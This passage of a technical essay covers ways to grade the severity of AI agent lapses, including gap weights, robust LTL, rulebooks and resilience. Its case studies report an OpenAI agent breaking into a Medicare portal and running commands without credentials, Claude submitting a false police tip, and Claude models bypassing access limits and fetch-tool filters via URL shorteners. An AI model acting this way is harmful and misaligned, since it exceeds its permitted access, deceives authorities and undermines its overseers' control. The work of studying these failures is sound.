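Measurement theory covers when numbers support comparisons. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification, an ordinal scale records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. On a ratio scale, the zero and the ratios also carry information, and only the unit is arbitrary, as with length in metres or feet. A claim is meaningful on a scale if it stays true under every relabelling the scale allows.

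Suppose a safety team can agree only on how to order single moves from worst to least bad: revoking access, the late closing, the busy operator, a step of leaving access open, and a request to the operator. The weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this order, and so do 9, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Run 3 totals 8 with either set, but run 1 totals 5 with the first and 9 with the second, so the choice of weights changes which run is worse. An order of moves is therefore not enough to rank lapses by their total weight.

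Ranking the runs by their heaviest single move is enough, and this is one of the payoffs that Henzinger and colleagues consider. Relabelling the weights while preserving their order can't change which move is heaviest, so run 1 comes out worse with both sets of weights. But this payoff ignores duration, so an agent that leaves access open for a year before revoking it gets the same grade as one that revokes it at once.

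The ranking also depends on where zero is set. An agent that leaves access open for one step and then asks a free operator has a gap of weight 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, less than the 5 for revoking at once. If we add 1 to every weight in the game, the totals become 8 and 7 and the order reverses, because the first gap has four moves and the second only two. Zero therefore has to mean "no harm" and can't be an arbitrary point like zero on the Celsius scale.

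The sums can rank lapses only if harms also add up. If one lapse is worse than another, it must remain worse when the same event follows both. This fails when harms interact, as when a leaked list of usernames and a leaked list of passwords may each do little damage alone but a great deal together. Harm can also level off. After an outsider has copied the file, another hour of open access may add almost nothing, but the game keeps adding 2 per step. A designer can correct this by splitting X into two vertices, one for before the copying and one for after, as long as the agent's operators can tell when someone has copied the file.

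Adding weights also means that enough small harms outweigh any large one. At 2 per step, 51 steps of open access outweigh an event of weight 100. People who believe that no amount of file exposure is as bad as a death cannot express this with finite weights. The large penalty M that can stand in for a hard rule does not solve this problem, because M is only guaranteed to exceed the finite ordinary values that an optimal controller can have. An observed agent need not be optimal, and it can leave a file open until the total passes M.

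Another difficulty is that the weights in the access game mix different units. The 2 for leaving access open stands for exposure, while the 5 for revoking it stands for interrupting the people who use the file. The value of run 1 therefore measures only the interruption. This is why an agent that waits and then finds a free operator gets a better grade than one that acts at once. A controller has to balance exposure against interruption, so it makes sense to include both in the weights when we synthesise one, but the resulting value does not measure how severe the exposure was. If we counted only exposure, giving each move from an exposed vertex weight 1 and every other move weight 0, the four runs would have the values 1, 1, 3 and ∞.

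When the units are mixed, the designer has decided that one interruption is as bad as two and a half steps of exposure. Reasonable people could set this rate differently, and no theorem about the game determines which rate is right. Run 3 remains worse than run 1 for every revocation weight below 8, so people who disagree about whether the weight should be 3 or 7 can still agree on the ranking. But the ratio between the two runs changes with the weight, so they would not agree that run 3 was 1.6 times as severe. It would be safer to vary the weights over the whole range that people find defensible and report only the comparisons that hold throughout.

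### The best case for the value

If the weights do measure harm that adds up from move to move, the gap value reflects how long an exposure lasted, which simpler grades do not. Suppose an agent leaves access open for k steps and then revokes it, and nobody opens it again. The gap value is 2k + 5. The simpler grades are the same for every k. A safety property gives the verdict "violated", the heaviest single move is 5, and the long-run average is 0.

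Later good behaviour cannot lower the grade either, because the heaviest gap never decreases. The running average, by contrast, falls with every quiet step after a lapse, so an agent could improve its record by doing nothing for a while.

Comparing controllers is more reliable than comparing incidents, because the arena, the weights and K can all stay fixed. The values, 5 for always revoking and 8 for always asking, hold against every environment in the model, so neither depends on which agent happened to meet a busy operator.

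The game also gives a baseline. No controller can guarantee less than 5 from C, so always asking is 3 above the best achievable value. This baseline matters when the specification itself requires a long return to compliance. In the ring game, the only winning play has value 18 · W, so an agent with that grade has made no mistake. A severity grade might therefore include both the weight of the gap and how far it exceeds the best achievable value. The agent could have guaranteed less than it got in run 3, but not in run 1.

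All of this holds only within a single model. If one company assigns a weight of 2 to each step of exposure and another assigns 20, their agents can behave identically yet have game values that differ by a factor of ten.

### Severity scales in use

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst chooses categories for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how far it could damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns these into a base score, which falls into a band such as "medium" or "critical". For version 4.0, released in 2023, experts ranked groups of flaws by comparing them with one another, and the scores are based on that ranking.

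A CVSS score is quite different from a gap value. The scale ends at 10, so scores cannot be added together, and the method does not imply that an 8 is twice as severe as a 4. The base score describes unchanging properties of the flaw, so it is the same whether an intruder used the flaw for a minute or a year. It also rates the flaw on the reasonable worst case, whatever happened in a particular incident, which makes it more like the value of a controller than the value of a run.

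The OECD's 2024 definitions for AI incidents use categories instead of numbers. An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly have led to harm. More serious cases of each have their own categories. These categories give at most a partial order, since they don't specify whether a serious hazard is worse than a minor incident.

### A breached portal and a false murder tip

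Two cases from 2026 show how much these choices can change a grade. In both, the reported direct effects were small, and the affected authorities found out only months later.

The first began on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient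 records, personal information or credentials.

The second began on 18 July, during an automated test at Anthropic in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page asked for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model used the police form to say it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

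Suppose first that the weights stand for time, with one unit per day, and that compliance returns when the company informs the affected authority. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the October date. Under these assumptions, the Medicare lapse is slightly more severe.

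The order changes if we look at each part of the delay separately. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

| Days counted | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| from the act until the company knew | at most 54 | 72 |
| from then until it told the authority | at least 29 | 9 |
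| total | 83 | 81 |

Which case is worse depends on the rule. Anthropic took longer to notice what had happened in the Philadelphia case, so that case is worse under a rule that requires companies to detect such acts promptly. The Medicare case is worse if the rule requires companies to report what they know, because OpenAI took longer to do that.

The length of the gap also depends on how "told" is defined. OpenAI emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email on 11 September and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Depending on which of these events restores compliance, the gap is 83, 84, 88 or 92 days, and the days after the 83rd are partly due to the government's own delay.

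If the weights stand for harm and the days of silence did no further damage, those days have zero weight and only the two acts count. Nobody has published a common unit of harm for breaking into a government server and inventing a witness statement in a murder inquiry, so the ranking depends on a judgement from outside the game. It might also depend on what could have happened. The tip was marked as spam, but the same conduct could have sent detectives after an innocent person if someone had read the tip. Like the free operator in the access game, the spam marking improved the run without improving the controller.

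CVSS shows the same split for the Medicare flaw. If we enter only what the agent reportedly did, with low damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability, version 3.1 gives a medium score of 6.5. If the flaw would have let an intruder take full control of the server, it gives a critical score of 9.8. CVSS doesn't account for reporting, so both scores would be the same if OpenAI had reported the breach the next morning.

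Designers could also combine harm and time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two acts has weight 10. We can compare them with an invented third case in which an agent does damage of weight 50 and its company reports it the same day.

| Weight per day of silence | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip | Invented third case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 50 |

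The most harmful act ranks as the least severe lapse with the higher daily weight and as by far the most severe with the lower one. The two real cases stay close together in both rows because their delays were almost equal and we gave the two acts the same weight.

The choice of K can have an even larger effect. Bot Mutiny reports, from the company's account, that Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms. If we take K from that list and do not count a false tip as destructive, every prefix of the run was compliant and the value is zero. If instead K requires that no outsider hold non-public government data, the Medicare gap may never close, because a company cannot undo having read a file. The value would then be infinite.

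Most of the time in these gaps also had little to do with the agents' decisions. Each agent acted within a short period, and the months that followed depended on how the companies searched their logs and whom they informed. A value measured in days therefore grades the agent and its company together. That is still worth knowing, and it is close to what the authorities complained about. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, also called the breach "unacceptable", and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that he criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

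Anthropic judged severity by other criteria. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. In assessing those earlier incidents, Anthropic had noted that the models kept to the exercises they were given, that each incident involved a single instance of Claude, and that no model tried to hide evidence of its actions. It also thought the behaviour unlikely to arise in ordinary use. These considerations are reasons to expect the same model to behave better or worse in other runs. That can't be inferred from the weight of one gap, which measures only the cost that builds up until the next compliant moment.

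## Which methods were designed to grade violations?

Gap weights come from a theory of synthesis, and they rank lapses sensibly only if someone has chosen weights that measure harm. Several other methods were designed to compare failures, or to show how close an agent is to one. They differ in what they grade and in what information the user must supply.

| Method | What it grades | Form of the grade | What the user supplies |
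|---|---|---|---|
| Robust LTL | a run | one of five truth values | an LTL formula |
| LTL with quality operators | a run | a number from 0 to 1 | a formula, and values for its basic statements |
| Rulebook | a run | a place in an order | a measure of violation for each rule, and priorities |
| Preference automaton | a pair of runs | whether the second is preferred | an automaton that compares runs |
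| Multi-property synthesis | a specification | the largest sets of requirements that an agent can guarantee together | a list of requirements |
| Resilience | a state of the game | how many disturbances it takes to defeat the agent | a list of possible disturbances |

### Five degrees of "always"

In ordinary LTL, "access is always closed" is either true or false, so one brief exposure counts the same as a permanent one. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) gives formulas of the form "always p" five possible values, where p is a statement about a single moment, such as "access is closed".

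| When p holds | Value of "always p" |
|---|---|
| at every moment | 1111 |
| at all but finitely many moments | 0111 |
| infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | 0011 |
| at least once, but only finitely often | 0001 |
| never | 0000 |

The four digits record whether p holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. These are Manna and Pnueli's safety, persistence, recurrence and guarantee properties, and *Being correct is not enough* (2021) uses this connection to explain why there are five values. Only 1111 counts as true, and the other four values are degrees of falsehood.

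There are five values because the grade should depend on how often p holds and fails, but not on the order. This means we can move any finite number of failures to the start of the run without changing the grade. Formulas built only from "always" and "eventually" don't distinguish ten failures in a row from one, so the only counts they can distinguish are zero, a positive finite number and infinitely many.

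Robust LTL gives "access is always closed" the values 0111, 0011, 0111 and 0001 in the four runs of the access game. Run 4, where access stays open for ever, is the worst, followed by run 2, where someone keeps reopening it. Runs 1 and 3 tie. Robust LTL separates run 1 from run 2, which the gap value could not do, and it needs no weights. But it ignores duration, so an exposure that lasts a year before the agent ends it also gets 0111. A finite log is of little use because it can rule out only the two extreme values.

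The wording of the rule also affects the grade. "Access is always eventually closed" can take only the values 1111, 0001 and 0000. The first three runs satisfy it fully, and run 4 gets 0001.

### Small failures of assumptions

Tabuada and Neider designed robust LTL mainly for specifications that make a guarantee depend on an assumption. In LTL, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent may do anything if its environment breaks the assumption even once. In robust LTL, the implication has the value 1111 if B's value is at least as high as A's, and B's value otherwise.

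Let p now mean "nobody has just opened access" and q mean "access is closed". The formula is "if always p, then always q".

| Run | always p | always q | Implication in LTL | Implication in robust LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0111 | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0011 | true | 1111 |
| 3 | 0111 | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| 4 | 0111 | 0001 | true | 0001 |

Someone opens access in every run, which breaks the assumption, so the LTL formula is true even of run 4. In robust LTL, run 4 fails because the assumption was broken only once but access never closed again. A controller that always achieves 1111 must keep access closed from some point on if the openings eventually stop. If they never stop but there are infinitely many moments without an opening, it must still close access infinitely often.

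In theory, this adds little computation, because synthesis is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, as it is for LTL. To deal with duration, *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) combines robust LTL with Prompt-LTL, a logic in which "eventually" can have a time limit.

### What "and" means

The value of "A and B" in robust LTL is the smaller of the two values, so breaking ten requirements gets the same value as breaking only the worst of them. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman's earlier logic for reasoning about quality uses the same rule, but its values are numbers between 0 and 1. As Tabuada and Neider describe it, the designer has to assign such a number to each basic statement. Quality operators then combine the numbers, for example by taking a weighted average.

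Tabuada and Neider point out that logicians have other definitions of "and" for such numbers. These can reverse the ranking of two runs, such as one that meets ten requirements to degree 0.9 each and another that meets nine fully and the tenth to degree 0.5.

| Value of "A and B" | Ten at 0.9 | Nine at 1, one at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| the smaller value | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| the product | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0 | 0.5 |

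The run with one serious failure is worse under the first definition, and the run with ten small failures is worse under the other two. The logic does not determine whether small failures should add up.

### Putting rules in order of priority

The same question arises with weights. Suppose an office agent sends one patient's record to a stranger, a lapse with weight 100. Another agent leaves 60 calendar entries visible overnight, each with weight 2, for a total of 120. By this measure, the second agent's lapse is worse.

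A lexicographic order prevents this. It compares the two lapses on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If protecting medical records comes first, the first lapse is worse regardless of how many calendar entries the second agent exposed.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) generalises this idea. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns every run a degree of violation, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit it could be the time spent above the limit, and for collisions with people the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The designer then ranks the rules, but does not have to rank every pair. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked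 rule that x violates less. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single line, this is the lexicographic order. Otherwise, some runs may be incomparable.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no single number can represent a lexicographic order if the violations can take any real value. With two rules, each degree of violation of the first would need its own interval of grades, to leave room for all the degrees of the second. The intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. There are not enough fractions for this, because the fractions can be listed one after another and the real numbers cannot.

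A single number is enough to grade violations if each rule is either kept or broken. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, gives each rule the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it in priority. If five rules are ranked from highest to lowest, their weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds more to the score (16) than breaking all the others together (15). But each rule counts once, so exposing 60 calendar entries scores the same as exposing one.

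### The price of strict priority

The main objection to a lexicographic order is that the slightest difference on the top rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. If the top rule protects medical records and a lower one protects calendars, letting a stranger glimpse one line of a medical record ranks as worse than publishing every calendar in the company.

An experiment by Censi and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy shows the effect on a car's planner. They fed the planner false data showing two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it could not avoid a collision. With one rule for all collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the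 other vehicle at a lower speed. When the team ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, the planner kept the car in its lane, even though the impact would be faster.

Designers can soften strict priority by giving several rules the same rank and merging them into a weighted sum. They must then decide again how much a violation of one rule counts relative to another, but only between rules of similar importance. Censi and colleagues report that nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups.

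### Choosing the least bad option

Least-violating planning uses such an order to choose a run when every available run breaks some rule. The usual method first minimises violation of the top rule, then minimises violation of the second without increasing violation of the first, and so on.

Mistakes at a high level can then be impossible to repair. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares this method with one that follows the gradient of a single function combining all the rules. The test used five driving rules and 150 scenarios in which the recorded human drive had satisfied the top three rules. Given the same number of computing steps, the two methods tied in 117 scenarios. In two others, the level-by-level method settled on a poor solution for the lane rule that the lower levels could not undo, and the car left the road and stopped.

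Some violations are justified. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that adds layers of exceptions to traffic rules. For example, a car must not cross a solid line unless it is carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A monitor can then report whether a violation was justified, which a weight or rank doesn't show.

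### Do people agree with the order?

Chang and colleagues tested their rulebook against human judgements, using an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of possible drives. The rulebook put safety-critical rules first, followed by road rules, and its choice matched people's preference in 80.9 per cent of pairs. Models trained on the dataset scored between 78.4 and 82.3 per cent. The median annotator agreed with the group's preference in only about 84 per cent of cases.

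The best order depended on the situation. When the team chose a separate order of priorities for each scenario, agreement rose from 81 to 86 per cent. But they chose each order to match the judgements for that scenario, so the gain does not show how such orders would perform in new scenarios. In one scenario, pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard order made the car swerve to keep more distance, but most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Severity can therefore depend on who is responsible, which a measure of distance leaves out.

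The team also varied how they measured each violation. Replacing a maximum with a sum can reverse a ranking in theory, but in this dataset, adding up all the moments at which the car was too close to another vehicle, instead of taking the worst moment, changed only six preferences. Checking only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, instead of its whole body, changed 69.

### Comparing runs with an automaton

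A rulebook still needs a numerical measure for each rule. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, instead use an automaton that reads two infinite runs, one step of each at a time, and accepts the pair if the second run is preferred. Such automata can express lexicographic orders over several regular requirements and orders that count how many requirements a run meets, but they cannot in general compare long-run averages.

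In the simpler, omega-recognizable case, the user sorts all runs into finitely many classes, each recognisable by an automaton, and lists which classes are preferred to which. Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026) place no restrictions on this list in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*. For example, the five values of "always p" give five classes ranked from best to worst. A company could instead leave "one leak, then perfect behaviour" and "no leak, but access always open" unranked relative to each other because its staff cannot agree.

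This freedom also allows lists that make no sense as rankings. In an example from the same work, an agent chooses between two outcomes and prefers each to the other, so it always has a reason to switch. A severity ranking must therefore have no such cycles. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin show that a computer can easily check whether a relation is a proper order.

*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a game without numbers, as the set of runs that the agent can be sure to improve on, or to match if the preference relation includes ties. One can then extend last month's incident into an infinite run that ends in a repeating cycle, and ask whether some controller guarantees a result at least as good. Answering this is as hard as solving a parity game, so the polynomial algorithm of November 2026 applies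 too.

However, there may be no best controller. Suppose an agent has time to close only one of two exposed files, and the user does not rank the files. For each file, some controller does at least as well as any run in which only that file gets closed, but no controller does this for both files.

### Which requirements can be met together?

An agent that does badly in a comparison of runs may have been given rules that were impossible to satisfy. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) examines the specification itself. Given a list of LTLf requirements, its algorithm finds every largest set that an agent can guarantee together, whatever the environment does.

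Suppose a colleague asks the file agent for a file at night. The agent should:

1. deliver the file by morning;
2. record its decision;
3. never publish a link.

The agent can promise the file or refuse. If it promises and the account system comes back in time, the agent can meet all three requirements. If the system stays down, the agent has to publish a link and meets only requirements 1 and 2. If it refuses, it meets requirements 2 and 3. The agent can therefore guarantee either pair, but not all three.

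The algorithm works backwards, like the one for safety games, but on pairs of a state and a set of requirements. It starts with the pairs where the state satisfies the whole set. It then adds a pair if the agent has a move after which, whatever the environment does, the next state and the same set form a pair it has already found. For the night request, all the results fit into one short formula, "not both 1 and 3". When there are many requirements, a formula is much more compact than a list, since 17 requirements have 131,072 subsets.

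Weinhuber and colleagues compared their tool with a program that tries the subsets one at a time and skips those that contain an impossible subset. They report speed-ups of up to a hundredfold, but the largest gains in the results they list are on games with 16 and 256 states. On games with more than ten million states, their tool was 1.6 to 9.3 times as fast. It solved a robot-navigation problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states in 17 minutes, while the other program took 47. The worst case is still doubly exponential.

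The method does not choose among the largest sets, so the user has to decide whether delivering the file matters more than avoiding links. It also covers only tasks that end, because the agent stops once it has met its requirements. For agents that run forever, Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu developed a related method in 2018. As Weinhuber and colleagues describe it, the designer separates hard requirements from soft safety requirements. The algorithm looks for a controller, up to a given size, that meets the hard requirements and scores as well as possible on the soft ones.

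### How many disturbances can a controller survive?

All the grades so far assume that the agent's moves have their intended effect. Dallal, Neider and Tabuada introduced games in which a move can occasionally go wrong, and solved them for safety properties. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) extended the solution to a much wider class of conditions, including all omega-regular ones.

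The arena has disturbance edges that start at the agent's vertices. When the agent moves, the play may follow one of these edges instead of the one the agent chose. The model sets no frequency for these disturbances, and the environment does not control when they occur. A strategy is k-resilient from a vertex if an agent following it from there wins every play with fewer than k disturbances. The vertex's resilience is the highest k that any strategy achieves. A resilience of 0 means that the agent can lose without any disturbance, and a resilience of 1 means that it can win but a single disturbance may defeat it.

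Here is a version of the access game with two ways to close access:

| Vertex | Who moves | Normal moves | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, closed | environment | C, X | none |
| X, exposed | agent | Q, S | none |
| Q, quick script | agent | C | L |
| S, staged procedure | agent | C | Q |
| L, leaked | environment | L | none |

The agent must keep returning to C. If the quick script fails, it releases the file permanently, whereas if the staged procedure fails, the agent can still try the quick script.

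The algorithm first gives resilience 0 to every vertex from which the agent loses an ordinary game, which here is only L. Then it alternates between two updates:

- **Disturbance update:** a vertex with a disturbance edge to a vertex of resilience k gets k + 1, unless it already has a lower number. Q therefore gets 1.
- **Risk update:** a vertex gets k if the environment can either make the agent break the specification or force the play to a vertex of resilience k or less. The algorithm uses the smallest such k. Nothing changes at first, because the agent can avoid Q by choosing S.

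The next disturbance update gives S the number 2, because its disturbance edge leads to Q. Every move the agent can make from X leads to Q or S, and the environment can move from C to X, so the second risk update gives both X and C the number 2. From C, the agent can survive any one failure if it always chooses the staged procedure, but two in a row defeat it.

Some vertices have no finite grade. If a failed staged procedure left the agent at S to try again, the agent could survive any finite number of failures there, but infinitely many would keep access open for ever. Neider and colleagues give such a vertex the grade ω. They give ω + 1 to vertices from which the agent wins despite infinitely many disturbances.

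The updates settle after at most 2|V| rounds, and the whole computation takes only polynomially longer than solving the game without disturbances. The computation requires a finite arena. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) addresses infinite arenas generated by a machine with a stack.

Resilience and gap weight can favour different controllers. If the quick script has weight 1 and the staged procedure has weight 5, the script gives the better gap value even though a single failure would be fatal. Neider and colleagues note that such trade-offs arise in weighted games generally. Resilience also doesn't account for probability, so two failures in a row count the same whether they happen every week or once in a century.

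Unlike the other grades, resilience also reflects near misses. Suppose the staged procedure fails once and the quick script then works. Access closes, so the agent has satisfied the recurrence property, and the gap may have added little weight. But while the agent was at Q, its resilience was only 1, and one more failure would have released the file permanently.

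## What is left of the guarantee when the environment does not fit the model?

Resilience covers moves that go wrong, but only those the designer has listed. The theorems about weighted limit games make a stronger assumption, that the arena describes everything that can happen. An agent that browses the web and runs software violates this assumption in at least five ways.

| Assumption | How an agent on the internet departs from it | What remains of the guarantee |
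|---|---|---|
| The arena is finite and contains every possible move. | Websites change, and the agent can find moves that nobody listed. | It survives missing agent moves, but not missing environment moves. |
| The agent sees the whole state. | It sees a page or a tool's output, not what is happening on the server. | Some games stay solvable at a higher cost, and others become undecidable. |
| The players take turns. | A site can change between reading and clicking. | It survives if the environment may always move last. |
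| The weights are known. | Someone has estimated them. | It survives if no estimate is too low. |
| The agent makes the moves that the strategy prescribes. | A language model chooses its own actions. | It survives, with a higher bound, if deviations are few and stay inside the arena. |

### Moves that nobody listed

Anthropic's report of October 2026 describes four categories of unintended actions by Claude models during tests and internal use. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of their own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. Because these are only examples, they don't show how often such actions occur.

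An arena can lack a move that the real environment allows. Suppose a tool fetches only addresses that pass a filter, and the designer draws one edge for each kind of permitted address. A URL shortener can give a blocked page a new address that passes the filter. Fetching that address looks like an ordinary permitted move, but it leads to a page that is unreachable in the arena.

The effect on the guarantee depends on whether the model omits moves of the agent or of the environment. Omitted agent moves do not change the value of a synthesised controller, because the controller never takes them and the possible plays stay the same. Omitted environment moves allow new plays, which can raise the value. A designer who is unsure can therefore give the environment more moves in the model than it really has, and the bound will still hold.

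But if a language model chooses the actions, a missing agent move matters a great deal, because the proof covers only the controller and a language model may take any move it finds.

An infinite arena causes a separate problem, since the agent may then be able to win without being able to bound its gaps.

### Moves that the strategy did not prescribe

Deviations inside the arena are easier to handle. An optimal strategy is optimal from every vertex, so an agent that has strayed can resume it from the current vertex. In the access game, suppose the agent should always revoke access but deviates at most k times per gap. Its worst single deviation is to ask a busy operator, which gives a gap of 8 instead of 5. With two deviations, it can leave access open for a step and then ask, which gives a gap of 10. Each further deviation adds 2, and without a limit on deviations the gap is unbounded.

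Fisman and Sudit's runtime consultants also allow for deviations, since each recommendation takes into account what the system actually did. For most of the payoffs they study, each recommendation takes constant time once the preparation is complete. But a consultant provides no bound, because it can't enforce its advice and because that advice is based on the best value that any continuation could achieve, rather than the best that the agent can secure against an opponent.

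### Turns and weights

The assumption about turns is the easiest to repair. Suppose the agent reads that a link is closed and moves on, while an outsider reopens the link in the same second. We can model this by adding an environment vertex after every agent move, so that the environment always responds to that move. A controller that wins in this model also wins if both act at once, because the environment then has less information. However, the model treats some winnable situations as lost, such as those in which the agent could succeed by choosing at random.

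Errors in the weights change the bound in proportion to their size. The worst gap of an agent that always asks has four moves, so if each weight is off by at most δ, the value lies between 8 − 4δ and 8 + 4δ. If every weight in the arena is at least as high as the true weight, the computed value is still a valid upper bound.

### What the agent cannot see

Suppose the agent looks after two files. From time to time someone opens one of them to outsiders, and an alarm sounds until neither is exposed. Revoking access to either file has weight 5. An agent that can see which file is open has value 5. An agent that detects only the alarm may revoke access to the wrong file first, so its value is 10. Tossing a coin to choose the first file lowers the expected weight of a gap to 7.5 but doesn't improve the worst case.

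This game is also no longer determined. The agent cannot guarantee a value below 10, because for every controller the environment has a sequence of openings that defeats it. But the environment cannot guarantee 10 either, because for every plan it might follow, some controller revokes access to the right file each time and has only gaps of weight 5. *Regret and Partial Observability in Quantitative Games* (Pérez, 2016) gives a small mean-payoff game with the same property.

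In a game with partial observation, states that look alike to the agent share an observation, and the agent's strategy can depend only on the observations and actions so far. The standard method tracks the agent's belief, which is the set of states consistent with this history. In the example, the belief after the alarm contains two states, and after an unsuccessful revocation it contains one. Treating each belief as a vertex gives a game with full observation, but n states can produce 2ⁿ beliefs. Pérez reports that safety, reachability and parity games with partial observation are EXPTIME-complete. So an algorithm can still decide whether an agent with partial observation can keep returning to compliance.

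Gap weights also remain computable. To test whether the agent can keep every gap at or below b, we give each vertex a counter that records the weight since the last compliant prefix and stops at b + 1. The arena is still finite, and the agent must now keep the counter at or below b and return to compliance infinitely often, which is an omega-regular condition. If the agent can win, it can do so with a finite-state strategy, whose value is finite, so trying successively larger bounds eventually finds the smallest one that works.

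Degorre and colleagues proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide, for every game with partial observation, whether the agent can keep its mean payoff (its long-run average) above a given threshold. Their proof used the limit inferior and a strict threshold. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (2013) settled the non-strict case, which Degorre and colleagues had left open, and Pérez concludes that the problem is undecidable for every version of the mean payoff. Hunter, Pérez and Raskin note in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret* (2015) that it remains undecidable even if the agent may use only finite-state strategies.

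The proof for a related energy game, which Pérez retells, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from a two-counter machine, a simple computer that can add to two counters, subtract from them and test them for zero. Such machines can perform any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one halts. In the game, the agent must announce the machine's steps one at a time and sees nothing in return. At the start, the environment chooses one of several checkers. One drains the agent's reserve if the steps are in the wrong order, another if the agent misreports whether a counter is zero, and another if it takes too long to restart the computation. The agent doesn't know which checker it faces, so it has to satisfy them all. It can do this with some finite reserve exactly when the machine halts, by repeating the halting computation forever. An algorithm that decided such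 games would therefore decide whether the machine halts.

If the initial reserve is fixed in advance, the energy game becomes decidable, but the problem is Ackermann-complete, so its worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Another way to recover decidability is to require a good average within a bounded window of steps instead of in the long run. *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows* (Hunter, Pérez and Raskin, 2015) proves that some versions of this condition are decidable with partial observation. A bound on every gap is a similar requirement, because the agent cannot make up for a long lapse much later.

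### The case for and against an adversary

Treating the environment as an opponent is clearly useful when real opponents exist. An attacker who writes a web page for agents to read may want money, data or disruption, and a controller that wins against every environment move defeats the attacker whatever the motive. The designer does not need to estimate how likely an attack is, which would be difficult because attackers change their behaviour once a defence works.

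The disadvantage appears as soon as the arena includes events that happen in any office. Suppose the system in the access game can reject a revocation, so that the agent uses up weight 5 and access stays open. The environment can then reject every attempt, so an agent that always revokes has infinite value. Asking the operator still has value 8. But if the operator can also stay busy indefinitely, the environment can prevent every return to compliance, so no controller has a finite value. This result is correct for the arena, but it doesn't help anyone choose between an agent that revokes access and one that ignores the problem.

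*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room. An adversarial environment opens a door while the robot is far away and closes it whenever the robot approaches. The robot loses, although no real set of doors behaves like this.

A designer can model different parts of the environment in different ways. For example, outsiders who might exploit an open file can remain adversaries, while rejected revocations become chance events with estimated probabilities.

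### Replacing the adversary by uncertain probabilities

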